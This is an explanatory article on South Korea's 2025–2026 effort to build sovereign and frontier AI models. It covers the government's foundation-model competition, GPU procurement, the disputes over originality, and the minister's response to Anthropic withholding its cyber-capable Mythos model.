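# South Korea's call to build frontier AI models: the May 2026 statement and what followed

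## Background: the minister, the ministry and the aim of third place in AI

On 29 May 2026 Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's deputy prime minister and minister of science and ICT (information and communications technology), said the country should try to build frontier AI models that match those of the United States and China. He was speaking at a press conference in Seoul on the government's first year, and The Investor reported that he called for more investment in chips, data and talent for this effort. Until then the government had favoured fields in which Korean industry was already strong, such as semiconductors, manufacturing and physical AI (AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines).

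### Frontier, foundation and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in the world at a given date. Bae's examples were Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, all from American companies. There is no fixed threshold, and a model that led a year ago may be ordinary now. A country trying to build a frontier model therefore has to aim for the level the leading models will have reached by the time it finishes.

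A foundation model is any large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses. The term includes frontier models, but most foundation models are far less capable. Kim (2026), in *AAII*, put the Korean models of August 2026 at roughly 300 billion to 750 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), against several trillion for the big technology companies' frontier models. These figures are only a rough guide to the gap in capability, because those companies seldom publish their parameter counts and a bigger model is not always better.

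An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Customers use a closed model through the developer's service, and the developer can cut them off. Many Chinese models are open, which has helped Korea a good deal. An expert interviewed for The Star's *South Korea has five years to act on AI gap with China* (2026) put Korea's gap with China at about half a year, measured by the time Koreans need to absorb and reproduce published technology. That estimate holds only while Chinese developers keep publishing. In July 2026, Bae told reporters that the United States had already moved towards closed systems and that China might follow, according to The Korea Times.

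To train a large model, a developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the errors. The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of parameters and the number of tokens, and a large model goes through trillions of tokens. This work runs on GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. No single GPU can hold a model of this size, let alone train it in a reasonable time, so developers connect thousands of them into one cluster. The chips constantly exchange results, which makes ten thousand GPUs at one site much more useful for training than the same number split across ten sites.

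Getting training data is as much a legal problem as a technical one. The National AI Strategy Committee, a body under the president, wrote in the national AI action plan it issued with the science ministry in February 2026, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), that the fair-use criteria in Korean copyright law are so vague that developers have to seek consent from one rights holder after another. The big foreign companies, meanwhile, had reputedly trained on everything on the internet and were spending heavily on books, exams and broadcasts that are not online.

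Skilled people are in one respect the scarcest of the three ingredients, because a government can't order them from a supplier. In *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership* (Ahn, 2025), Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, said that only a handful of people in Korea, including Bae, could handle a frontier model from start to finish.

### What officials have meant by sovereign AI

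Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run and change without another country's permission. A country can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a Korean company can download a Chinese open-weight model, run it on its own machines and change it as it likes, and nobody abroad can switch it off. But the company did not build the model, and it may not be able to build the next one. Korean officials have used the term to refer to different combinations of these abilities.

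The foundation model project, the competition among Korean developers that the government launched in 2025, defines a qualifying model by its origin. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) quotes the official definition, a "domestically designed and pre-trained model developed from scratch". This excludes a foreign model that a Korean company has only fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller body of data for its own purposes.

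When reporters asked Bae to define sovereign AI on 25 June 2025, two days after his nomination as minister, he said he wanted models for the fields in which Korea excels, such as manufacturing, medicine and biotechnology, that were good enough for use abroad. The Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyunghoon, Minister of Science Nominee* (2025) reports that he did not want to define sovereign AI as a model specialised in Korean because, he said, language barriers between models had more or less gone and developers everywhere now competed by the same global standards. Others took the aim to be mainly about language. The Strategist's *Lee Jae-myung's AI aspirations for South Korea may be too ambitious* (2025), for instance, described a Korean-language model as part of the new president's policy.

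That refusal made it harder to claim success. A government could call a model that specialises in Korean a success if it were the best in the world at Korean, even if it were weak at everything else. Under a global standard, the only comparison that counts is with the American and Chinese models. Even so, in 2025 Bae described a set of strong specialised models. His statement of May 2026 went well beyond that, because a general-purpose model at the level of Claude or Gemini is a much larger undertaking.

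Sovereignty can also mean control over who sees the data. In the action plan, the committee told the science ministry to build a Korean language model for cybersecurity, partly to end dependence on foreign companies' general models and partly to keep sensitive information about threats from leaving the country. Such a model has to be good enough and run in South Korea, but it need not be the best in the world.

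In the column *국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분*, Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeob (2026) explained more clearly than officials had how the government's AI programmes differ. In his account, the foundation model project aims for independence, frontier AI aims for world-best performance, and "AI for All", a planned free public chatbot service, is meant for everyone to use. An entirely Korean model can still be mediocre, and even an excellent one may depend on American hardware, since the Korean teams of 2026 were training on chips from the US company Nvidia.

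### The minister, the ministry and the presidential office

Bae came to government from industry. He has a doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, from Kwangwoon University in Seoul, according to BMBWF's *CV Kyunghoon BAE Minister of Science and ICT Korea* (2026), a profile on an Austrian government site. He worked at the defence electronics firm Samsung Thales, then in research at the mobile operator SK Telecom from 2011 to 2016. He moved to the LG conglomerate in 2016 and became the founding president of its AI laboratory, LG AI Research, in 2020. Ahn credits the laboratory under Bae with Exaone, a large language model that appeared in 2021, went on sale in 2023 and became open source with its third version in 2024. A version built for step-by-step reasoning followed in March 2025.

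President Lee Jae-myung nominated Bae on 23 June 2025. Reporters soon asked about a conflict of interest, since LG AI Research was likely to enter the government's model competition. Bae answered that no single company could create a whole AI ecosystem and that he owned no Korean shares. He took office on 17 July, as Financial News' *Bae Kyung-hoon, Minister of Science and ICT, Inaugurated* (2025) reported. LG AI Research entered the competition, and in August 2026 it was one of three teams to advance to the next stage.

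The ministry rose in rank under the new government. Its minister is now also a deputy prime minister, for the first time in 17 years, according to Digital Today's *MSIT says it has laid groundwork for South Korea* (MSIT is the ministry's English abbreviation). Bae also chairs a regular meeting of ministers on science and technology, which began in November 2025. Of the committee's 326 recommendations to government in the action plan, the science ministry leads on 121, and the education ministry comes next with 32. The higher rank does not guarantee funding, though. When the committee asked the ministry to found a national institute for superintelligence research, it told the ministry to settle the plan with the budget ministry. The Asia Business Daily's *Construction Begins on National AI Computing Center, Infrastructure Expansion Underway* mentioned calls for more staff and authority to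 match the new title.

The president's AI secretary designs the national strategy and the science ministry carries it out. Lee created the post in June 2025 and gave it to Ha Jung-woo, who had run the AI Innovation Center at Naver, the country's leading internet company. According to AI Matters' *South Korea Appoints Naver's Ha Jung-woo as First AI Policy Chief*, Lee's chief of staff introduced Ha as a pioneering advocate of sovereign AI. Ha and Bae, engineers from rival corporate laboratories, now ran AI policy, and both had argued for home-grown models before they took office. Bae had told a parliamentary hearing earlier in 2025 that going without a home-grown model would be like "forfeiting national strategic assets".

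The arrangement lasted less than a year. Lee accepted Ha's resignation on 28 April 2026 so that Ha could stand for parliament in Busan. Digital Today's *Vacant presidential office AI post raises questions* reported that people in the industry were dismayed and pointed out that the largest AI projects were unfinished. The vice-chair of the strategy committee also left to stand for parliament, and Bae filled in for him, according to The Asia Business Daily (2026). When Bae called for frontier models on 29 May, he was minister, deputy prime minister and stand-in vice-chair of the committee, and the presidential office had no AI secretary. Ha lost in Busan by 1,382 votes, according to The Korea Times (2026). He returned at the end of August as the committee's standing vice-chair, and the legislator Lee Hai-min became AI secretary, according to MLex's *South Korean president fills two vacant AI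 policy posts, creates third* (2026).

### Third place

All these people were working toward President Lee's aim. In his 2025 campaign he promised to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and to put 100 trillion won (about $72 billion) of public and private money into AI over five years. The Strategist noted at the time that nobody had made clear where the money would come from.

Bae said in June 2025 that he meant to reach the goal within two or three years. But he cautioned that even a country in third place would be very far behind the United States and China, so Korea had to come third "close behind" the leaders. He also thought the government should first define "top three".

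Korea's rank in AI depends on what is counted. Stanford University's annual AI Index lists notable new models by country. Korea had one for 2024, Bae's own Exaone 3.5, and eight for 2025, which put it third in the world. The Australian think tank behind The Strategist tracks high-impact research instead, and in mid-2025 it placed Korea between fourth and eleventh in the various AI technologies, with India third. When Ha returned to government, he defined the goal differently. In Financial News' *AI policy shifts from strategy to execution* (2026), he described it as influence over the supply chains that AI depends on. Korea can do well by that measure without a leading model of its own.

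When Bae said in May 2026 that Korea was on course, he cited the Stanford count. That count is a fair measure of how much Korean developers were producing, but it does not show how far behind they were. A country can hold third place on it for years while the two leaders get further ahead.

### What Korea had and what it lacked

Korea's greatest advantage in AI is memory. A GPU's speed depends on how quickly memory can supply it with data, so AI systems place stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor. SK hynix is the world leader in this product, Samsung Electronics is its main domestic rival, and both supply Nvidia. This gives Korea more bargaining power than computing power, because the memory is exported as a component and returns inside GPUs that Korean buyers have to compete for like everyone else. In a sign of that bargaining power, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen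 Huang, promised President Lee in October 2025 that Korea would get 260,000 GPUs by 2030. Draudt-Véjares and Lee list Samsung, Hyundai Motor Group, SK and Naver as the recipients.

Korea also has a manufacturing industry in which to use AI. Hyundai owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics and plans to start producing humanoid robots at a factory in Georgia in 2028. President Lee often presents the country as a place where companies can test AI in real factories and cities. Korea's internet and telecoms companies have experience of building models. Naver unveiled its first large language model, HyperCLOVA, in 2021, and by 2025 Naver and the telecoms company KT were developing models for Thailand and Saudi Arabia.

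In 2025 Korea had nowhere to train a very large model. Draudt-Véjares and Lee estimate that the United States and China hold over 90 percent of the world's computing power. "Infrastructure is the foundation, and Korea doesn't have the infrastructure it needs," Choi said that June. The largest project planned at the time was a data centre for 60,000 GPUs, to be built by SK Group and Amazon's cloud division. In its action plan, the strategy committee asked the science ministry to secure at least 50,000 GPUs by the end of 2028, but admitted that this would still be too few for a top-three country. Electricity may prove as hard to get as chips, because slow permitting has delayed more than half of the main state utility's planned grid projects.

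The Asia Business Daily reported in May 2026 that companies had also invested too little in infrastructure and models in the past, though by then they were discussing plans with the government that went beyond the 260,000 GPUs. Korea trains good engineers but loses many of them. It ranked fourth from last among the mostly rich countries of the OECD for retaining AI specialists.

All this made a reasonable case for leaving the frontier to others, and the strategy committee came close to making it in February 2026. It wrote that the American and Chinese lead in technology, capital and market size was too great for Korea to overcome by catching up alone, and that Korea should build on its factories and chips and lead in physical AI. Yet in the same document, three months before Bae announced the frontier ambition, the committee told the science ministry to plan how it would use the new GPUs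 for large-scale training, including a government "global frontier AI" project.

According to Kim, Bae told the cabinet in 2026 that GPUs had been so scarce in the summer of 2025 that the ministry set up its model programme as a competition for them.

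## June 2025 to spring 2026: a competition to build a national model

The science ministry opened the foundation model project to applicants on 20 June 2025, three days before President Lee nominated Bae as minister. According to AI Matters' *South Korea Launches Ambitious Project to Build Homegrown AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT*, the ministry meant to choose up to five teams, evaluate them in stages and finish with two. Every team had to release its models as open source and involve university and graduate students. The models were to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading models released in the previous six months.

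Fifteen consortia applied by the deadline of 21 July. Ten passed a document review, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), a long analysis in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. On 4 August the ministry, by then under Bae, named five winners. Their leaders were LG AI Research (Bae's old laboratory), SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI (the games company NCSoft's AI firm) and the startup Upstage. Each consortium included universities and other companies, many of which hoped to use the model. The losing applicants included Kakao, KT and Motif Technologies, a very small startup.

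The ministry planned to eliminate one team about every six months until two were left, and to support those two until the end of 2027. The remaining teams would get the eliminated teams' resources, which made sense while GPUs were scarce. But public elimination can also hurt good companies. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) cites an industry official who said people had worried from the start that eliminated companies would look technically incompetent.

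### Chips, data and people

The state gave the teams GPUs, data and help with hiring, and Bae asked for more of all three in May 2026. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) valued the support for the five teams at 200 billion won in total. Kan and colleagues put the whole project's budget at about $350 million, which they call a rounding error compared with what American laboratories spend.

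Upstage, NC AI and LG each got to use either 512 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, then its newest generation, or 1,024 of the older H100s. Renting 1,000 GPUs for one team for the second half of 2025 cost the state 31 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive*. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, which were also competing, got no GPUs at first because the ministry had hired them to supply the chips it rented for their rivals. They would not qualify for GPUs of their own until the second half of 2026.

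All five teams asked for data. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams* lists 10 billion won for data the ministry would buy for all of them, 2.8 billion won for each team to build its own datasets, and broadcast and video material worth 20 billion won. Most of the money went to Korean companies for books, news articles and video, according to Kan and colleagues.

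The ministry had also offered to match up to 2 billion won a year in pay and research funds for researchers recruited from abroad. Only Upstage applied, which is surprising because South Korea loses many of its AI specialists.

### Why the 95 percent target kept moving

A target set as a share of recent rivals' performance rises whenever those rivals improve. In slides from 2025, Taewon Kim, who directs AI policy research at the state's National Information Society Agency (NIA), showed scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one index. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, led with 73 points. The best Korean model, LG's Exaone 4.0, had 64, or 88 percent of Grok 4's score. LG would have needed a little over 69 to reach 95 percent.

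Suppose LG then gains six points in half a year and reaches 70, which passes the old mark, but in the same six months somebody else releases a model that scores 80. The mark is now 76, and LG is still at 88 percent. The percentage rises only if a team improves faster, in proportion, than the leaders do. Without the six-month rule, a team could choose a rival from the year before and declare success.

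The percentage also depends on the test. A much weaker model can reach 95 percent of the top score on an easy test, where the best models all score above 95, but only 50 percent on a hard one, where it scores 20 and the leader scores 40. The result therefore depended a lot on who chose the tests and the rivals, and in the first evaluation the teams had some say in both.

### The models of December 2025

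The teams had less than five months between their selection and 30 December 2025, when they presented their models to the public in Seoul. SK Telecom estimated that it built its model in about four months. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage all used a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary ("dense") model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore be large enough to hold a lot of knowledge while using a fraction of the computation that a dense model of the same size would need.

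The figures below come from four technical reports from 2026: LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report*, SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report*, Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* and Naver Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Design | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 236 billion | 23 billion | 8 of 128 experts, plus 1 shared | 11 trillion tokens |
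| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | 519 billion | 33 billion | 8 of 192 experts, plus 1 shared | about 10 trillion tokens |
| Solar Open (Upstage) | 102 billion | 12 billion | 8 of 128 experts, plus 1 shared | 19.7 trillion tokens |
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think (Naver) | 32 billion | 32 billion | dense, with an encoder for images and video | 6 trillion tokens in the first of four stages |

NC AI's entry was in the 100-billion-parameter class, according to ETRI, a state research institute in its consortium.

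SK Telecom's model has five times as many parameters as Upstage's, but the two took similar amounts of training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. For K-EXAONE that gives 6 × 23 billion × 11 trillion, or 1.52 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the figure LG published. For Solar Open it gives about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. SK Telecom estimated its training compute from its hardware. It expected to run 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for 75 days at 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. It later raised the number of chips to 1,536.

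Upstage also chose its model's size to suit the chips it had. Its engineers had 480 B200s, three months and a goal of 20 trillion tokens, so they settled on about 100 billion parameters, with 10 billion active. Their first runs on the B200s processed 4,000 tokens per second per chip, and software fixes raised this to 7,200. The fixes cut the time 480 chips need to process 19.7 trillion tokens from nearly four months, which would have missed the deadline, to about 66 days.

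The companies were also short of Korean text, which, unlike chips, they could not rent. Upstage wrote that Korean makes up 0.8 percent of the indexed web. Its training text included 13 trillion tokens of general English and only 1.1 trillion of general Korean. To compensate, Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, using an earlier model of its own and other open models. SK Telecom used a small model to rephrase Korean web pages, and it also extracted text from a large collection of PDFs. After the main training, LG used data from the ministry and its agencies to improve its model's Korean.

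LG wrote that a shortage of data centres and chips had limited earlier Korean models to tens of billions of parameters. Its own Exaone 4.0 had 32 billion, and K-EXAONE, built with the government's GPUs, has more than seven times that. This suggests that in its first half year the project let Korean developers train larger models than they could before, which is as much as it could reasonably have done in that time.

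### The first evaluation

The ministry announced the results on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, a review by ten outside experts for 35, and an evaluation by 49 specialist users, including AI startup founders, for 25. LG came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. The ministry withheld the other teams' totals to protect the companies, but The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported some component scores.

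| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | LG AI Research | Average of five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 33.6 | about 30.4 (from the other averages) |
| Expert review | 35 | 31.6 | 28.5 |
| User assessment | 25 | 25 | 20.8 |
| Total | 100 | 90.2 | 79.7 |

The benchmark score had three parts. LG got 9.2 out of 10 on the NIA's tests, the same as SK Telecom, and 14.4 out of 20 on 13 widely used international tests. The remaining 10 points were for benchmarks agreed with each team separately, and LG and Upstage both got full marks. More than half of all the points LG lost were on the international tests, the part closest to the project's original aim.

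Reporters asked how close the Korean models were to the best in the world. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister for science, answered that LG and some others had reached 100 percent or more of the performance of the target models they had set for themselves, according to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). He admitted that there was still a gap to the frontier, which he called a "moving target". Matching self-chosen targets is weak evidence of meeting the 95 percent goal unless those targets were the leading models of the previous six months.

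Two teams were eliminated, although only one elimination had been expected. NC AI had the lowest score. Naver Cloud was eliminated regardless of its score because the ministry ruled that its model was not original enough. Naver accepted the decision and said it would not try to re-enter the competition.

### What counts as "from scratch"

The argument about originality had started two weeks earlier, on 1 January, when Ko Seok-hyeon, the head of a competing startup, alleged on social media that Upstage's Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the signals inside the network, and found a similarity of 96.8 percent in places.

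This was weak evidence if Ko used cosine similarity, the usual measure, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers. LayerNorm parameters normally start at 1 and stay positive, so even unrelated lists point in much the same direction. For example, the unrelated lists (1, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction.

Upstage replied the next day with a public session in Seoul for about 70 people from industry and government, and some 2,000 more watched online. Digital Today reported that Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. These are much better evidence, because a model trained from random numbers starts out useless and improves step by step, and its checkpoints record that improvement. Ko apologised.

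Kim also argued that a team may use ideas from other models' architectures. Upstage's engineers wrote that they kept their expert settings close to those of GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. SK Telecom took its attention method, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ryu said that experts had criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom credited their references, but saw this as an ethical matter, not grounds for disqualification.

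Naver had reused weights (a model's parameters) as well as a design. Its model relied on a vision encoder, a separate network that turns images into numbers a language model can process. In early January critics pointed out that the encoder's weights closely matched those of an encoder from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver didn't deny it, and its technical report names Qwen2.5-VL as the source of the encoder's architecture, so the dispute was over whether the reuse mattered.

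Naver argued that the encoder was a small part of the whole, that it already had encoders of its own, and that using a good existing one was efficient. A representative told The Asia Business Daily (*Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*) that the encoder was "a kind of tool" and that Naver could switch to one of its own later. Kan and colleagues also defend Naver, writing that the government had been unclear about what teams could take from open source and settled the question only after the teams had submitted their models.

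The ministry answered that teams had to train a national model themselves, starting from freshly initialised weights. Ryu did not object to open-source tools in general, but he wanted teams to do their own training "rather than free-riding on someone else's training experience". He said the call for applications and the briefing sessions had covered the point and that Naver had never asked about it. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), he told reporters that Naver's explanation came too late to count.

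Some commentators also warned that a foreign owner might revoke the licence. This seems the weakest argument against Naver, since the ministry itself accepted that the encoders carried no licensing restrictions. A stronger argument is that a team that borrows an encoder has not shown that it can build one, even though Naver could run and change its model without anyone's permission. Naver showed that it could build one in June 2026, about five months after the disqualification, when *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) introduced Naver's own vision encoder.

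Accounts differ on whether Naver trained the borrowed weights further. Ryu said that Naver had used them "frozen", or unchanged, but Naver's technical report describes the vision encoder of the 32-billion-parameter model as "unfrozen throughout training", so that it could learn Korean script, landmarks and other local content. Ryu may have been talking partly about another Naver model, because he also mentioned an audio encoder, and the report describes none for this model, which takes in text, images and video. In any case, further training of Alibaba's weights would not have met a rule that required new ones.

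The rule also allows a lot of foreign help. Upstage used answers from GLM-4.5-Air and a Qwen model to train the classifier that sorted its training questions by difficulty, and much of its synthetic text came from other developers' open models. A team that trains on another model's output benefits from someone else's training experience, even if its own weights start from random numbers. It would be hard to forbid this without forbidding the methods that nearly all developers now use. But it makes "from scratch" a matter of degree. Ryu more or less conceded this when he promised clearer criteria for the second round, with points that depended on how much of the training a team had done itself.

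### How Motif joined

Removing two teams left the ministry with three, one fewer than it had planned. It opened an extra call to any capable company, including the two it had just removed. The three remaining teams started the second stage at once, because their rented GPUs would otherwise have stood idle. Ryu promised the new team the same total time and support as the others, and said the ministry could shift the evaluation by about a month to make up for the late start.

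The place went to Motif Technologies, which had not been chosen in the first selection in August 2025. Kan and colleagues describe Motif as a company of fewer than 30 people that had split off from the AI software firm Moreh in February 2025, had raised only $17 million and had access to 768 B200s. Its first model, released in June 2025, had 2.6 billion parameters, about a ninetieth of K-EXAONE's size. By May 2026 the ministry was supporting Motif alongside LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, but Motif was eliminated in the second evaluation in August 2026.

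### GPUs for the state and for industry

The ministry meant to rent GPUs for the teams until mid-2026 and then move the teams to state-owned GPUs. This plan was older than Lee's government. In the South Korean government's *'국가 AI역량 강화방안' 후속조치* (2025), an April 2025 follow-up to an earlier AI strategy, ministries proposed to rent 2,600 GPUs from companies straight away, buy about 10,000 by the end of the year, and build a National AI Computing Center. They set aside 2,000 of the rented GPUs for a project called WBL. WBL was probably an early name for the model competition, since Upstage called its planned model "Solar WBL", for "World Best Large Language Model".

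The purchase went ahead in July 2025. The ministry committed 1.46 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) to some 13,000 GPUs, to be run by three cloud companies. The OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Operator | GPUs | Of these, for the government |
|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 B200 | 6,120 |
| Naver Cloud | 3,056 H200 | 2,296 |
| Kakao | 2,424 B200 | 2,040 |

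The government's share is about 10,500 GPUs, and the companies keep the rest for their own use. The largest cluster, at NHN Cloud, has 510 servers with eight GPUs each, or 4,080 in total. That is eight times as many as a team in the competition had in 2025. But the GPUs are also for universities, research institutes and other companies, which apply for them through a common platform.

The April plan for the National AI Computing Center included a special purpose company, meaning one created only for this project. The ministries wanted to choose a bidder by August 2025, set up the company by October, start work in November and open the centre by 2027. Up to half of its chips were to be Korean by 2030. The Asia Business Daily has since reported that construction has begun.

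The national target for GPUs rose several times in a year. Lee's planners began with a target of at least 50,000 for universities, institutes and small companies. According to Financial News' *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon* (2025), Bae told legislators on 13 October that Korea would have the 50,000 by 2028 and 200,000 by 2030, counting both public and private purchases. After Nvidia's promise later that month, the 2030 target rose to 260,000.

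Companies will own most of these GPUs. The state's share is at least 50,000, the number the strategy committee gave the ministry in its action plan. If those count towards the 260,000, companies will hold about 210,000. Samsung alone reportedly plans a factory computing centre with more than 50,000. Companies will buy their GPUs for their own purposes, and the government can't simply assign them to a national model. On 29 May 2026, at the press conference where he called for frontier models, Bae repeated the target of 260,000 and said the government would try to get more. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AIDC Special Act and GPU Procurement Positive*, the state's programme had 13,000 GPUs in use, which it had bought the year before.

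## April and May 2026: Claude Mythos and the minister's statement

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic judged the model so good with code that only the most skilled people could still beat it at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had taken a few weeks to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Human reviewers had missed a few of them for decades.

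Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, were all American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for a small set of companies.

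The British government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview, so the evidence of its abilities doesn't come only from its developer. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute called the model a step up from earlier frontier models and found the clearest improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

Until then, Korean companies could mostly pay for access to the best American models. Now the best one was not on general sale, and an American company was choosing who could use it.

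### "Whether Korea can develop" a Mythos

The Korean government first treated the news as a security problem. At a meeting of science and technology ministers on 30 April, Bae called international AI competition a "total national war", and the ministers discussed a joint response to AI cyber threats, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Competition Is a Total National Effort*. Meanwhile, reporters kept asking Bae whether Korea would join Glasswing.

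He answered on 13 May, at the first meeting of a council of 17 experts that the science ministry had set up to discuss long-term strategy. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Should Develop AI Models Like 'Mythos'* reports that he found the questions regrettable and said the real question was whether Korea could develop a model on a par with Mythos. Before the meeting, he had told reporters that the government was actively exploring membership but did not need to fixate on it.

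Exploring Glasswing membership while hoping to build a model was sensible, because membership would help sooner. A member could start looking for flaws within weeks, whereas a Korean Mythos was years away even by the optimistic estimate of Shin Jin-woo, a professor at KAIST, the country's leading science and technology university. He predicted at the same meeting that with focused investment Koreans would be discussing a Mythos of their own in two to three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's longer report, *Korea Must Develop AI Models Like Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. Even if he is right, Korea could still be well behind, since Anthropic had reached Mythos 5.1 by October 2026.

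Bae also told the council that long-term plans were ageing very quickly. In 2020, the ministry had written a strategy for 2045 without foreseeing generative AI. He cited two forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work about as well as people. Google DeepMind expected it by 2030, he said, and Anthropic perhaps within one or two years. He concluded that the council should ask whether policies set for 2030 still made sense.

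### The press conference of 29 May

Sixteen days later Bae reviewed the government's first year at a press briefing at the Seoul Central Post Office, with the first vice minister and the head of the ministry's science and technology innovation office. Most of the briefing was about subjects other than frontier AI, including a record research budget, mobile data plans and scholarships.

According to The Investor, Bae said the time had come for Korea to try to build frontier models as well. This was not a promise to build one, and he said the attempt would require much more aggressive investment in GPUs and infrastructure. He said the computing power the state was giving the foundation model teams was still far from enough to challenge frontier models.

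On the same day, he named the state's GPU programme as the ministry's greatest achievement and, according to Digital Today, said that researchers no longer blamed a lack of GPUs for poor results. The two remarks are compatible, because a few hundred GPUs can make a big difference to a university laboratory but be of little use for training a rival to Claude.

### General services and cybersecurity

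Bae's first reason was that general AI services now need to be as capable as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. A factory can use a narrow model that does one job well, but chatbot users may ask about anything and can quickly switch to an American service if the answers are poor. At another press conference on 20 July, Bae said that many citizens used American services and that industry used Chinese open-weight models, as Seo (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과"*.

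The ministry's own plans suggest that he overstated the point. AI for All, its planned free chatbot, had to run on at least 80 percent domestic models (Kim and Han, 2026, *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too*), so the ministry evidently thought that models below the frontier were good enough for a general service. They may be good enough for a free service that helps with government paperwork, but they seem much less likely to win paying customers from ChatGPT.

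The argument from cybersecurity was stronger. Bae said that Korea could apply AI in ways that suited its own needs only if it had its own capability, and that this was essential in cybersecurity too. Glasswing's members, for example, were to scan their own systems and open-source software. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, Korean users get the update like everyone else. But unless a Korean organisation has access to the model, nobody in that arrangement has much reason to examine a program that only Korean banks or ministries use, although an attacker with a comparable model would.

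Mythos is also evidence against the cheaper alternative of building a specialised Korean security model. Anthropic attributed Mythos's ability to find flaws to its strong general coding and reasoning. If that is right, a small model trained on security data will probably miss much of what a frontier model finds. The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* reported in July that the ministry was nevertheless planning a specialised model. Like the model in February's action plan, it would keep sensitive data in the country, and the ministry could have it years before a frontier model.

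Bae's argument leaves out the possibility of secure access to someone else's model. Britain's institute could test Mythos Preview without having built it. In August Anthropic made the model's successor, Mythos 5, available in a security product, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October it opened a scheme with three levels of access for which qualifying security professionals could apply, so defenders who could wait half a year had a better chance of access. But such access can be lost, as Koreans had seen in June, when the United States placed an export control on Mythos 5, which Nam (2026) mentions in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. The strength of Bae's argument depends on how likely one thinks another such loss is and how long it would last.

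### Would the gap widen after AGI?

According to The Asia Business Daily, Bae also argued that once someone achieves AGI, the difference in speed will become exponential. He said a country that wants to reach AGI has to try to build frontier models first.

The usual reasoning for this is that AI that can do research helps its owner build better AI. Suppose the leader's capability, on some scale, is twice the follower's, and both double every year. The ratio stays at two and the follower stays one year behind. If AGI then lets the leader double every six months while the follower still doubles every year, after two years the leader has grown sixteenfold and the follower fourfold, so the ratio has risen from two to eight.

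This argument depends on the follower carrying on as before. If Korean developers can rent the leader's AGI or download an open one, their research speeds up too, and the ratio may hardly change. The gap widens sharply only if the leaders keep their best systems to themselves. That was mostly speculation before April 2026, but it became much more plausible when Anthropic withheld Mythos, its best model, from most customers, although it did so for safety reasons and still gave some customers access.

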